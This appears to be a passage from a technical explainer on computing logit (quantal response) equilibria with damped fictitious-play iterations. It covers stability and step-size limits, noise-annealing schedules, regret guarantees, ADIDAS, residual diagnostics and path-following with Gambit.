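The diagonal blocks of H⁻¹J are zero too, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, another has a positive one, and dividing by a small enough τ raises that real part above 1. The equilibrium can therefore stay stable as the noise falls only if all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as they are in matching pennies.

So and Ma call a mixed Nash equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are purely imaginary for every positive-definite H of this block form, and therefore for every possible cost. The equilibrium is locally uniformly stable if this also holds at all strategy profiles near it. In a two-player game, J is the same at every strategy profile, so the two properties are equivalent.

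They prove convergence for a game whose only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed and locally uniformly stable. For any admissible cost, the iteration converges from every starting point close enough to the smoothed equilibrium if

α ≤ ½ × τ²/(τ² + W²),

where W bounds the size of the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J. The distance then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt/2), up to a constant.

The eigenvalues explain the form of this bound. If κ = iω/τ, the Pythagorean argument used for matching pennies gives the limit α < 2τ²/(τ² + ω²). When W = ω, the bound from So and Ma is a quarter of this limit, and the margin lets them obtain a simple convergence rate. In matching pennies, where W is 1, their bound allows steps of up to 0.005 at τ = 0.1, about half the best constant step.

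The bound also gives the overall rate. The distance from a Nash equilibrium, measured in payoffs, is at most proportional to τ. The step has to be proportional to τ², so the number of iterations is of order 1/τ², ignoring logarithms. After T iterations, the best achievable payoff error is therefore of order T^(−1/2), and halving it takes about four times as many iterations. This matches the order 1/ε² that Faizal and colleagues proved for zero-sum games, but the result is weaker in that it covers only starting points within some radius of the smoothed equilibrium, and that radius may shrink with τ.

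So and Ma extend the result to some equilibria with unused actions. Every unused action must be strictly worse than the ones in use, so that noisy players drop it quickly as τ falls. Stability then depends only on the game without the unused actions.

### The limits of the non-convergence result

They also show that if a fully mixed Nash equilibrium is not uniformly stable, the iteration fails for at least one choice of costs. With those costs, any smoothed equilibrium close to the Nash equilibrium is unstable at all sufficiently low noise levels, whatever the step size. The result does not establish failure for the entropy cost, so it does not rule out convergence of the damped logit iteration.

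Hofbauer and Hopkins proved the two-player version in 2004. They showed that a two-player game must be a rescaled zero-sum game if it has an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that is stable at low noise for all costs. Uniform stability therefore identifies no new two-player games, and So and Ma's condition is mainly useful for games with three or more players. For example, a network game meets the condition if it has a fully mixed equilibrium and every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

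A small change to Shapley's game shows why the choice of cost matters. Player 1 still earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Player 2 now wants to avoid a match, and earns the following:

| | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 1** | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| **Player 1: 2** | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Player 1: 3** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Each column sums to 8, so uniform play is an equilibrium. The game is not a rescaled zero-sum game, so by Hofbauer and Hopkins's theorem some pair of costs makes uniform play unstable at low noise. But with logit responses, κ² is −5/(9τ²) or −3/(9τ²), so every κ is purely imaginary, and the damped logit iteration is locally stable at every noise level if the steps are small enough.

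So and Ma hope to strengthen their result from failure of the iteration for at least one cost to failure for almost all costs. This game is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Because the two values of κ² are real and distinct, a small change in the costs' curvature cannot turn them into a complex pair. They also stay negative, so the equilibrium stays stable for a range of costs around entropy.

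Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, worked out which mixed equilibria of games with three actions per player are locally stable when the noise is small, and concluded that learning can sometimes justify mixed equilibria. According to Hofbauer and Hopkins, their simulations with random games suggest that a significant share of the games with mixed equilibria have one that is stable for some form of noise. The iteration therefore does not necessarily cycle in games outside the guaranteed classes. If another solver can supply the equilibrium, a user can check whether small steps can reach it by computing the eigenvalues of the linearized logit response.

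It is also unclear whether the destabilising costs always correspond to some distribution of payoff shocks. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjecture, but have not proved, that their theorem still holds for the narrower class of costs derived from shocks.

### When both players gain from cycling

Players can benefit when the iteration fails to converge. In the equilibrium of Shapley's game, each player earns 1/3 per round. If player 1 instead always plays action 1 while player 2 mixes equally between actions 1 and 2, each earns 1/2. Both players do better, so the equilibrium is not weakly Pareto optimal.

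So and Ma prove that this kind of improvement is impossible near a locally uniformly stable equilibrium if we count only strategic payoffs. A player's strategic payoff is the gain from playing the current strategy instead of the equilibrium strategy while the others' strategies stay as they are. It leaves out any part of the player's payoff that depends only on what the others do, because the iteration ignores that part. At a locally uniformly stable equilibrium, no nearby strategy profile gives every player a positive strategic payoff.

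With two players, let d and e be the players' displacements from equilibrium, and let A and B be their payoff matrices, with each player's own actions as rows. The strategic payoffs are d·Ae and e·Bd. If both are positive for some pair of displacements, each player gains by moving further in the same direction. Some choice of costs then produces an eigenvalue with positive real part, so the equilibrium is not uniformly stable. For more players, So and Ma restrict each player to a line through the equilibrium and show that the signs of certain determinants of J rule out a joint gain.

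The theorem concerns mixed equilibria, but a pure equilibrium can also be stable and bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem also does not determine how players behave after they leave an unstable mixed equilibrium, and So and Ma ask whether some learning process moves away from it in a direction that benefits everyone.

In Shapley's game, the players earn more in the long run by cycling than they would at the equilibrium. At very low noise, they spend almost every round in one of the six cells where one player earns 1, so their payoffs add up to about 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. Each player's running average payoff rises and falls with the cycle between about 0.41 and 0.59, so it stays above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

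### What time averages still guarantee

If play cycles, averaging over time might seem an obvious remedy. It usually does not produce a logit equilibrium.

With steps of 1/t, each strategy is already an average of all past responses, and this average cycles. Averaging the strategies again does not help, because the latest low-noise cycle always accounts for about 90% of the iterations so far, and the new average follows it.

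With a constant step, the average strategy over many cycles converges. The changes in strategy over a complete cycle sum to zero, so the average strategy equals the average logit response. But because the logit response is nonlinear, the average response to a changing opponent generally differs from the response to the opponent's average strategy. In Shapley's game, the average over the 18-iteration cycle is uniform play, which is the equilibrium, but only because the cycle is symmetric across the three actions. In a less symmetric game, the average can be a profile other than the equilibrium, with a large residual.

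Benaïm and Hirsch proved that when the frequencies keep cycling, the long-run average of any quantity that depends on the players' actions, such as a player's payoff, ends up within the range of the quantity's expected values along the cycle. If the frequencies converge, the average converges to the quantity's expected value at the equilibrium.

A stronger guarantee limits each player's regret per round against the best single action. In a two-player game with sampled actions and steps of 1/t, let ū be a player's vector of average payoffs after t rounds, with one entry for each action, and let b be the logit response to ū. As in the zero-sum case, the proof relies mainly on the function G(u) = τ ln Σᵢ exp(uᵢ/τ).

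1. Suppose the actions earn v in the next round. This changes ū by (v − ū)/(t + 1), and the slope of G is b. The total (t + 1)G after the round therefore exceeds tG before it by about G(ū) + b·(v − ū).
2. Since b·ū = G(ū) − τH(b), this increase equals b·v + τH(b), which is the player's expected payoff in that round plus τ times the entropy of the response.
3. Adding up T rounds and dividing by T shows that G(ū) is about equal to the average expected payoff plus τ times the average entropy. The error is at most of order ln T/(τT).
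4. G(ū) is at least the highest entry of ū, and entropy is at most ln n for n actions. The player's average expected payoff is therefore at most τ ln n below that of the best single action, apart from the vanishing error.

The argument requires no assumption about the opponent's behavior, so it holds whether or not play converges. In Shapley's game at τ = 0.1, neither player's long-run regret can exceed 0.11 per round. With three or more players, the argument also holds if each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games, as in Jordan's game. Otherwise it can fail when players record each opponent's frequencies separately, because their expected payoffs then ignore any correlation between opponents.

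When every player's regret is small, the observed frequencies of action combinations are close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution from which no player would gain by committing to a single action in advance. Outside two-player zero-sum games, the players' separate frequencies need not form an approximate Nash equilibrium, because their actions may be correlated. In Shapley's low-noise cycle, the players almost never land on the three cells where both earn nothing, whereas independent uniform play would put them there a third of the time. A user therefore cannot obtain a logit equilibrium by averaging such a run.

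## Lowering the noise to approach a Nash equilibrium

In the runs so far, τ stayed fixed while the steps shrank, and the target was the logit equilibrium for that τ. A user who wants a Nash equilibrium can also lower τ during the run. "Annealing" can mean either procedure, so it is worth checking which quantity a program reduces. In the Heads-and-Tails game, the two targets are close only if τ is small:

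| τ | Player 1 plays Heads | Player 2 plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.598 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.191 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.104 |
| 0.01 | 0.511 | 0.100 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.1 |

As τ falls from 10 to 1, the Nash gap drops from 1.69 to 0.47, but player 1's strategy moves away from its Nash value. The strategy starts to move back only when τ is below about 0.9.

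### Generalised weakened fictitious play

Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved a convergence result that covers falling noise. Their process updates the strategies by

x_{t+1} = x_t + α_{t+1}(b_t + M_{t+1} − x_t).

Here b_t is a profile of approximate best responses, in which each player earns within ε_t of the best possible payoff against x_t, and M_{t+1} is an error such as the noise from sampling actions. There are three conditions:

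1. The steps α_t tend to zero and have an infinite sum.
2. The response errors ε_t tend to zero.
3. Take any stretch of iterations whose steps add up to at most S. The sum of the terms α_{t+1}M_{t+1} over such a stretch must tend to zero as the stretch starts later, for every S.

The process then follows the best-response dynamic, which is the logit dynamic with exact best responses in place of logit responses. Leslie and Collins conclude that every limit point of the process is a Nash equilibrium in potential games, two-player zero-sum games, and two-player games where one player has two actions and the payoffs contain no exact coincidences.

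A logit response with falling noise fits this definition. With n actions, its expected payoff is at most τ_t ln n below that of a best response, so ε_t = τ_t ln n tends to zero whenever τ_t does. The damped iteration has no sampling error, so M is zero. If the players sample their actions, the third condition holds with probability one when the steps shrink faster than 1/ln t.

The third condition requires the errors M_{t+1} themselves to vanish or cancel. A stretch of fixed length S contains more and more terms α_{t+1}M_{t+1} as the steps shrink, so errors that all point the same way add up to about S times their size. Ju, Fang and Luo (2024), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, apply the framework to a poker algorithm that averages action probabilities separately at each decision point. The definition averages complete plans of play, so they treat the difference as the error M. They argue that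 the condition holds because each term tends to zero, but this is not sufficient.

The theorem allows τ to fall at any rate, but it doesn't extend convergence to all games. In Shapley's game, lowering τ below 1/6 makes a stable equilibrium unstable. Leslie and Collins also cite a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that dynamics in which each player considers only their own payoffs cannot converge to equilibrium in every game.

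### How fast the noise can fall

Leslie and Collins's result concerns the strategies x_t, which average past responses. The responses themselves can keep swinging if τ falls too fast. In matching pennies at low noise, a step is stable only if α is below about 2τ², so τ has to stay above √(α/2). The lowest stable noise level therefore depends on the steps:

| Step size | τ must stay above | Value at iteration 10,000 |
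|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.71 × t^(−1/2) | 0.007 |
| t^(−2/3) | 0.71 × t^(−1/3) | 0.033 |
| Nagurney and Zhang | 0.59 × t^(−1/4) | 0.059 |

With steps of 1/t, the true requirement is slightly stricter because τ also changes noticeably between iterations. Suppose τ_t = c/√t. Near the equilibrium, each iteration multiplies the distance r by about

1 − 1/t + 1/(2c²t),

so r shrinks in proportion to t^(−1 + 1/(2c²)). The logit responses depend on r/τ, which is proportional to r√t and changes like t^(−1/2 + 1/(2c²)). They settle only if c is above 1. If c is below 1, the strategies still approach uniform play because the steps shrink, but the responses keep swinging between Heads and Tails. Sampling actions leads to a similar limit. After t rounds, the players' frequencies are typically off by an amount of order 1/√t, so their responses settle only if τ falls more slowly than that.

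The limit on how fast the noise can fall is different when the opponent may play anything. *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (Faure and Benaïm, 2011) proves that a player's long-run regret vanishes against any opponent if the rationality λ_t = 1/τ_t tends to infinity but grows no faster than t^ν for some ν below 1. Growth in proportion to t can be too fast. In the paper's example, a player earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, while the opponent alternates between Heads and Tails. With λ_t = t and a suitable initial belief, the player matches in about 42% of odd rounds and 34% of even ones, whereas an exact best responder with the same belief would never match. Always playing Heads would match in half of all rounds, so the player's regret stays near 0.12 per round.

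### The √t schedule in regret proofs

Proofs of low regret usually let the rationality grow like √t because this balances two terms in the regret bound. The fixed-noise argument from the previous section bounds regret per round after T rounds by τ ln n plus an error of order ln T/(τT). Lowering the noise reduces the first term and raises the second, and ignoring logarithms, they balance when τ is about 1/√T.

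Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the resulting theorem for two-player zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. With a rationality of order √t, the players' average strategies form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after order ln(n + m)/ε² rounds, where n and m are the players' action counts. The damped iteration with steps of 1/t computes exactly these averages. The theorem doesn't require the current responses to converge, and in matching pennies λ_t = √t is the borderline case c = 1.

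Many programs run the same method under the name exponential weights or multiplicative weights. They multiply each action's total past payoff by a learning rate η. The total is t times the average, so the rationality is ηt, and a rationality of √t requires η = 1/√t. Roughgarden's notes give η itself as √t, which would make the noise fall much too fast.

If η is constant, the noise τ falls in proportion to 1/t. This is too fast for an unlimited run, but it works over a fixed number of rounds T if η is small enough. A standard choice for n actions is η = √(2 ln n/T), which brings τ down to 1/√(2T ln n) in the last round. In matching pennies, τ stays above 1/√t for the first 72% of the run.

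Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, use this relation in zero-sum games with too many actions to list. Their program starts with a few actions and adds new ones as it finds good responses. An earlier method restarted from uniform play whenever it added an action. Their program instead applies the logit formula with rationality ηt to every action's payoff against the opponent's average strategy, which gives a new action the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. They also tested dividing ηt by a constant β, which raises the noise at each restart if β is above 1. With a suitable β, their runs often ended much closer to a Nash equilibrium than with either ηt undivided or a uniform restart.

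### Solving at one noise level and restarting at a lower one

Instead of lowering τ at every iteration, a program can find the logit equilibrium at one noise level and use it as the starting point for the next:

```
x = uniform play, τ = a high noise level, α = a step that is stable at τ
loop:
    run the damped iteration from x until the residual is below the tolerance
    if it does not converge even with smaller steps:
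        stop and report the last τ solved
    if the Nash gap of x is small enough: stop and return x
    τ = τ / 2
    α = α / 4
```

Matching pennies shows why the step α must shrink along with τ. Suppose both players start by choosing Heads with probability 0.6, with τ = 0.5 and α = 0.2. After 50 iterations, the distance from the equilibrium is about 0.001. If τ then falls to 0.1 but α stays at 0.2, ten times the new limit, each iteration multiplies the distance by about 2.15, and after six iterations it is close to 0.1. With α = 0.0099, the distance keeps shrinking, but it takes about 460 iterations to fall by a factor of ten, compared with 21 at τ = 0.5.

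At low noise, halving τ means dividing α by four, so each stage takes about four times as many iterations as the previous one for the same improvement. All the earlier stages together therefore take only about a third as many iterations as the last one.

Each reduction in τ should not be too large. At the Heads-and-Tails equilibrium for τ = 0.5, lowering τ to 0.4 raises the residual from zero to 0.05, but lowering τ directly to 0.1 raises the residual to 0.19. The size of the reduction matters little in a two-player zero-sum game, because the logit equilibrium is unique and a run with shrinking steps converges to it from any starting point. Small reductions are more useful when there are several equilibria, or when a proof guarantees convergence only from nearby starting points.

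A gradual schedule is simpler to program and needs no tolerance, but the equilibrium keeps changing while the strategies adjust toward it. Solving in stages gives an accurate logit equilibrium at each noise level and shows where the method fails. Suppose one payoff in Shapley's game changes slightly, so that uniform play is no longer an exact equilibrium. With strict enough tolerances, a staged program would solve τ = 0.25, fail at τ = 0.125 for every step size, and report 0.25 as the last level solved. A gradual schedule would drift into the cycle without warning.

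### The path from uniform play

To find which Nash equilibrium falling noise leads to when a game has several, we can look at all pairs of a rationality λ and a logit equilibrium at that λ. These pairs solve a system with one more unknown than equations, so in almost every game they form smooth curves that never branch or cross.

At λ = 0 the only solution is uniform play, so the curve of solutions that starts there cannot return to λ = 0. It also cannot end at a finite λ or join itself, so it must continue to ever larger λ. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that in almost all games it leads to a single Nash equilibrium, which they called the limiting logit equilibrium.

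The coordination game with payoffs of +1 and −1 is one of the exceptions. Its curve splits into three at τ = 1 because the two actions are exactly equivalent. If both players earn an extra 0.02 whenever they play the first action, the equilibrium condition becomes x = tanh((x + 0.01)/τ), and the path no longer splits. The players lean towards the first action by 0.31 at τ = 1, and end up always choosing it as τ falls. The other two equilibria lie on a separate curve that appears only at lower noise.

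The path need not lead to the best equilibrium. Suppose two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while Hare always gives 3. Against uniform play Stag gives 2 on average, so the path moves towards Hare. The probability of Stag falls from 0.5 to 0.281 at τ = 2, 0.059 at τ = 1 and 0.0025 at τ = 0.5. An equilibrium in which both usually hunt stag exists only when τ is below about 0.28, and the path never reaches it, so the hunters end up with 3 each instead of 4.

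Two-player zero-sum games have a simple rule. Let (x, y) be the logit equilibrium at some τ, and (x\*, y\*) any Nash equilibrium.

1. In the logit equilibrium, neither player can raise expected payoff plus τ times entropy by switching to the Nash strategy. Adding the two inequalities gives τ(H(x) + H(y)) ≥ x\*·Ay − x·Ay\* + τ(H(x\*) + H(y\*)).
2. The strategy x\* guarantees player 1 at least the value of the game, and y\* holds player 1 to at most that value. So x\*·Ay is at least as large as x·Ay\*.
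3. The logit equilibrium therefore has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium.

As τ falls to zero, the path leads to the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy, the one that mixes most evenly. Logit equilibria are similarly helpful in zero-sum network games, which can have many Nash equilibria but have only one logit equilibrium at each positive τ, as *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) notes. That paper keeps τ fixed and uses the logit equilibrium as an approximate Nash equilibrium.

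In other games, the path may turn back, so that τ has to rise for a while before it can fall again. A program that only lowers τ loses the path at the turning point and may end at a different equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the success of annealing to the solution at each λ being unique and locally stable, but neither property holds in general. The coordination game has several equilibria at low noise, and in Shapley's game the path stays at uniform play, which is unstable under the logit dynamic once τ is below 1/6.

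### ADIDAS

*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2022) presents ADIDAS (average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling), an algorithm that follows the path without using the logit dynamic. It minimises the sum of the players' gains from switching to their logit responses, where each gain is measured in expected payoff plus τ times entropy. This sum equals τ times the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between strategies and logit responses, so in two-player zero-sum games it is the Lyapunov function V. In other games the logit dynamic may not lower it, so ADIDAS takes gradient steps that aim to lower it directly.

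The program starts from uniform play at τ = 100 and halves τ only when its estimate of the deviation measure falls below a threshold. Gemp and colleagues prove convergence for a simpler version that knows all the payoffs, assuming that the path has no turning points. Suppose raising λ by Δ moves the equilibrium by at most σΔ, and gradient descent finds the new equilibrium from anywhere within a distance r. If each stage ends within ε of its equilibrium, the next start is close enough whenever σΔ + ε ≤ r, so Δ can be at most (r − ε)/σ. (Their theorem prints σ(r − ε), which multiplies by σ where it should divide.)

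The full program has no such proof because it estimates payoffs from sampled play, and a response to sampled payoffs is biased. In one of their examples, a safe action always pays 0. Two risky actions each pay 1 or −2, depending on which of two equally likely actions the opponent takes, and one pays 1 whenever the other pays −2. The safe action is best on average, but a best response to a single draw never chooses it. At τ = 1, the logit response to the true average payoffs plays the safe action with probability 0.45, while logit responses to single draws play it with an average probability of 0.26. At τ = 10, both probabilities are about 0.34. The bias is therefore small early in the run and grows as τ falls. ADIDAS reduces it by keeping a running average of past payoff estimates.

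Sampling makes much larger games feasible. With seven players and 21 actions each, the full payoff tables contain 12.6 billion numbers, while one gradient step needs fewer than 22,000. Gemp and colleagues tested a game of this size, based on the board game Diplomacy, in which each player chooses one of 21 trained bots to play for them. Estimating every table entry by simulation would have taken over 100 million matches, even after allowing for symmetry. ADIDAS brought its estimated deviation measure below 0.03 with less than 2.5% of that number. Halving τ automatically gave a lower final value of this measure than fixed settings did. The strategies moved erratically without an entropy term and stayed close to uniform with a large one.

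That run used a different kind of entropy, Tsallis entropy, and Gemp and colleagues leave open whether its path leads to the same Nash equilibrium. The run shows that ADIDAS can find an approximate equilibrium in a game of this size, but not that it finds the limiting logit equilibrium.

ADIDAS used ordinary entropy in several smaller games. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins between battlefields, it solved versions with three players and 286 actions each, and with four players and 66 actions each. On the four-player version, an existing program that traces the path took 101 minutes to reach a deviation measure of 0.066, and ADIDAS reached a lower deviation in about three minutes. ADIDAS also made progress on a variant of Shapley's game and on a six-player game where one or both of the standard low-regret methods stalled or diverged.

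The results were not always better. In a ten-player game about whether to visit a crowded bar, a low-regret method found the same equilibrium much more quickly. In the Blotto games, halving the noise automatically led to about the same deviation measure as well-chosen fixed noise levels, so its main advantage there was that nobody had to choose τ. With only five Diplomacy bots, ADIDAS used about five times as many samples as estimating the whole table would have taken. The comparisons used the best settings found for each method, and a user with a new game would have to search for them.

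### Annealing with estimated payoffs or continuous strategies

When players learn only from their own payoffs, lowering τ too fast stops them from trying actions that seem bad. Leslie and Collins deal with this by setting

τ_t = (highest estimated payoff − lowest estimated payoff)/(ρ ln t).

At iteration t, the logit response then makes the action with the highest estimated payoff exactly t^ρ times as likely as the one with the lowest. With ρ = 0.1, this ratio is only 5 after ten million rounds. Every action keeps a probability of at least order t^(−ρ), which is enough to keep the estimates accurate if the strategies change sufficiently slowly. The process then meets the conditions for generalised weakened fictitious play with probability one. In the paper's test on a two-by-two game equivalent to a zero-sum game, the strategies spiralled towards the Nash equilibrium over ten million rounds.

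Faster schedules can fail. *NashPG* (2025) reports experiments with magnetic mirror descent, a related method that Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023. They used gradients estimated from sampled play and shrank the entropy term during training. Training was slow and later diverged, even though the learning rate fell too. Each update in magnetic mirror descent moves the logarithm of a strategy about a fraction ητ of the way towards the logarithm of the logit response, where η is the learning rate. The method's convergence proof requires η to be at most a constant multiple of τ, so this fraction is at most of order τ², as in matching pennies. Sampling noise and bias make late training even harder.

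Continuous strategies may require much slower cooling. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Lu and Monmarché, 2025) studies games in which every pair of players plays a zero-sum game and each player chooses from a continuous range of actions. It proves exponentially fast convergence at fixed τ, and convergence to a Nash equilibrium when τ falls logarithmically. Players in this model search by small, noisy local moves, and escaping from a poor region behind a payoff barrier of height h takes time of order exp(h/τ). If τ fell like a power of time, this waiting time would soon exceed the length of the run. In finite games the logit formula compares all actions at once, so a program given the payoffs can lower τ much faster.

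*Guiding Agents of Quantum Games to Equilibrium using Matrix Exponential Fixed-Point Iteration* (2026) lowers the temperature after every iteration in games whose strategies are quantum states. It shows that if the strategies converge as the temperature tends to zero, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. This follows by continuity, because each strategy is a smoothed best response to the others and the smoothing disappears in the limit. The argument doesn't show that the strategies converge; whether they do depends on the game and the temperature schedule.

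## Checking the result and choosing another solver

The damped iteration returns a strategy profile even if it runs out of iterations before converging. The residual measures how far that profile is from the logit responses to it. The change between successive iterates shrinks as the steps get smaller, even while the strategies cycle. If a program records only this change, dividing each change by its step size recovers the residual.

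### Reading the residual

It is best to plot the residual on a logarithmic scale against the sum of the steps so far, which is the time covered in the logit dynamic. Near a stable equilibrium, the error shrinks exponentially in that time, so the plot approaches a straight downward line, perhaps with ripples. In a two-player zero-sum game, the residual eventually falls by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. If the dynamic cycles, the plot settles into a wave of constant height and width. Plotting against the iteration number instead stretches this wave out as the steps shrink, and its last part can look like a plateau or a slow decline.

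Slow convergence can also look like a cycle. At τ = 0.2, the equilibrium of Shapley's game is barely stable. Between iterations 10 and 10,000, steps of 1/t add up to 6.9 units of time, and the residual falls only to about a third of its value at iteration 10. Plotted against the sum of the steps, the residual declines steadily, by about 15% per unit.

A persistent wave can occur because the steps are too long or because the dynamic itself cycles. Repeating the run with half the constant step distinguishes the two causes. If the steps were too long, the strategies converge or at least circle more tightly. In matching pennies at τ = 0.5, for example, reducing α from 0.6 to 0.3 makes them converge. If the dynamic cycles, the wave keeps roughly the same height, and each cycle takes about twice as many iterations.

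### What a small residual leaves open

The residual can be much smaller than the distance to the equilibrium. In the coordination game at τ = 1, uniform play is the only equilibrium. If both players choose the first action with probability 0.55, their logit responses choose it with probability 0.5498. The residual is 0.00017, although each player's probability is 0.05 from its equilibrium value.

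To see when this happens, let M be the matrix of derivatives of the logit responses with respect to the strategies. Its eigenvalues are the κ of the earlier sections. A small displacement d from the equilibrium moves the responses by Md, so the strategies differ from their responses by r = d − Md. Solving for the error gives

d = (I − M)⁻¹ r.

If one of the κ is close to 1, a tiny r can hide a large d. Two kinds of game rule this out:

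- **Above the contraction threshold**, the responses shrink distances by a factor c = (N − 1)θ/(2τ) below 1, so the error is at most the residual divided by 1 − c. In the coordination game at τ = 2, that is twice the residual.
- **In two-player zero-sum games**, Md is at a right angle to d near the equilibrium, if we measure distance with the weights used earlier. By Pythagoras, r is then at least as long as d.

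For zero-sum games, the duality gap of the game with entropy terms is another measure, and it works far from the equilibrium. This gap, used in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021), is the same quantity as the Lyapunov function V.

A small residual doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique either. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that deciding whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, so a fast test that works for every game at low noise is unlikely. For games outside the classes with a uniqueness proof, the practical check is to run the solver from many starting points.

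### Checking stability

The eigenvalues of M show whether the iteration can hold an equilibrium, and with what step size. For two players with strategies x and y and payoff matrices A and B, each with its own player's actions as rows, the calculation is short:

```
P = (diag(x) - outer(x, x)) / τ
Q = (diag(y) - outer(y, y)) / τ
M = [[0,      P @ A],
     [Q @ B,  0    ]]
κ = eigenvalues of M
α_max = smallest value of 2 * (1 - Re κ) / |1 - κ|²
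```

P and Q turn changes in payoffs into changes in logit probabilities. With more players, M has one block for each pair of players, and the payoffs in each block are averages over the other players' strategies.

As before, each step multiplies a part of the error by 1 − α + ακ. The absolute value of this factor is below 1 exactly when α is below 2(1 − Re κ)/|1 − κ|², which gives the last line. If some κ has a real part above 1, α_max is negative and no step size works. For the Heads-and-Tails game at τ = 0.1, the formula gives the limit of 0.044 found earlier.

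Zhuang and colleagues test stability with the undamped iteration and doubt that unstable equilibria are useful predictions of behaviour. This conclusion depends on players moving all the way to their logit responses. For example, the Heads-and-Tails equilibrium at τ = 0.5 is unstable in their test but stable with a little damping.

The perturbation test described earlier avoids building M, but the run has to be long enough. In Shapley's game at τ = 0.16 with α = 0.01, the growing part of a disturbance takes about 4,000 iterations to increase tenfold. The disturbance as a whole may shrink during the first few hundred iterations because its other parts die out.

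| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residual forms a wave that shrinks when α is halved | steps above the stability limit | reduce α further |
| Residual forms a wave that keeps its height at any α | the logit dynamic cycles | raise τ, or use path-following |
| Residual falls steadily per unit of time but slowly per iteration | steps too small | hold the step constant at a larger stable value |
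| Residual falls slowly even per unit of time | an eigenvalue with real part close to 1 | finish with Newton's method |
| Residual is tiny from the first iteration | the run started near an unstable equilibrium | perturb the starting point |
| Different starting points give different answers | several equilibria | report each one |

### Path-following

When no step size works, a path-following solver can still find the equilibrium. It traces the curve of logit equilibria that starts from uniform play at a rationality of λ = 0. *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences* (Turocy, 2002; journal version 2005) shows how to do this numerically. Gambit, a free game theory package, uses this method and is the existing program that ADIDAS outpaced on the four-player Blotto game.

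The unknowns are λ and the logarithms of all the probabilities. For each player, every pair of neighbouring actions gives an equation

ln yⱼ₊₁ − ln yⱼ = λ(uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ),

and one more equation makes the probabilities sum to 1. From a known point on the curve, the program repeats three steps:

1. **Predict.** Find the direction in which all the equations continue to hold to first order, and move a distance h that way.
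2. **Correct.** Apply Newton's method to return to the curve.
3. **Adjust h.** Lengthen the next step if the correction converged quickly, and shorten it if not.

This works well in the Heads-and-Tails game. To keep the arithmetic simple, we raise λ directly from 0 to 0.1. At uniform play, Heads gives player 1 a payoff four units higher than Tails, and player 2 is indifferent. The log-odds of Heads therefore initially change at a rate of 4 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, which predicts probabilities of 0.599 and 0.500 at λ = 0.1. One Newton step changes these to 0.5975 and 0.4951, which are accurate to six decimal places before rounding.

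The real method measures h along the curve instead of in λ, because the curve can fold back. In *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method*, Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2010) illustrate this with a single equation in x and λ. Its curve passes λ = 0.3, turns back below it, and then turns forward and passes it again, so the equation has three solutions at λ = 0.3, where x is 0.610, 0.707 or 0.783. A program that steps along the curve finds all three, but it can still miss equilibria on separate curves, as in the stag hunt.

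### Why path-following can return an unstable equilibrium

Newton's method solves the equations without simulating how players adjust their strategies, so it can find an equilibrium whether the logit dynamic would move towards it or away from it. The equations for a fixed λ become singular only where some κ equals 1. In Shapley's game, the equilibrium loses stability at τ = 1/6, where the critical eigenvalues are 1 ± i√3. Neither equals 1, so the program gives no sign of the change and reports uniform play at every lower noise level. Checking whether players could learn the equilibrium requires computing the eigenvalues separately.

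In the symmetric coordination game, κ equals 1 at τ = 1, where the curve splits. According to Bland and Turocy, a path-following program usually continues straight through such a point, and the computed direction changes sign there. A common bug in home-made code is to ignore this sign change, which makes the program turn back and get stuck at the split.

### Using Gambit

By default, Gambit starts with a step of 0.03 along the curve, and each later step can be at most 10% longer or shorter than the last. It stops when no player could gain more than 10⁻⁸ of the game's payoff range by switching actions. In an example in its documentation, λ has passed one million when it stops. If each step is 10% longer than the last, λ can reach one million in about 160 steps, and late in the run it doubles about every seven steps. In matching pennies, by contrast, the damped iteration needs about four times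 as many iterations each time τ halves.

This stopping rule is for Nash equilibria. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, a tutorial for the Python version, shows which function to use for other purposes. `logit_solve` returns only the approximate Nash equilibrium at the end of the curve. `logit_solve_branch` returns points along the curve, but the user can't choose their λ values in advance. `logit_solve_lambda` computes the logit equilibrium at a given noise level τ when λ is set to 1/τ.

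Another function, `logit_estimate`, fits λ to observed choices. Finding the best fit takes almost no computation beyond tracing the curve, because the tracing already calculates how every probability changes along it. Bland and Turocy compared this method with the shortcut of calculating payoffs from observed frequencies. In simulated auctions with a true λ of 16, the median estimate was 16.1 with path-following and 12.9 with the shortcut.

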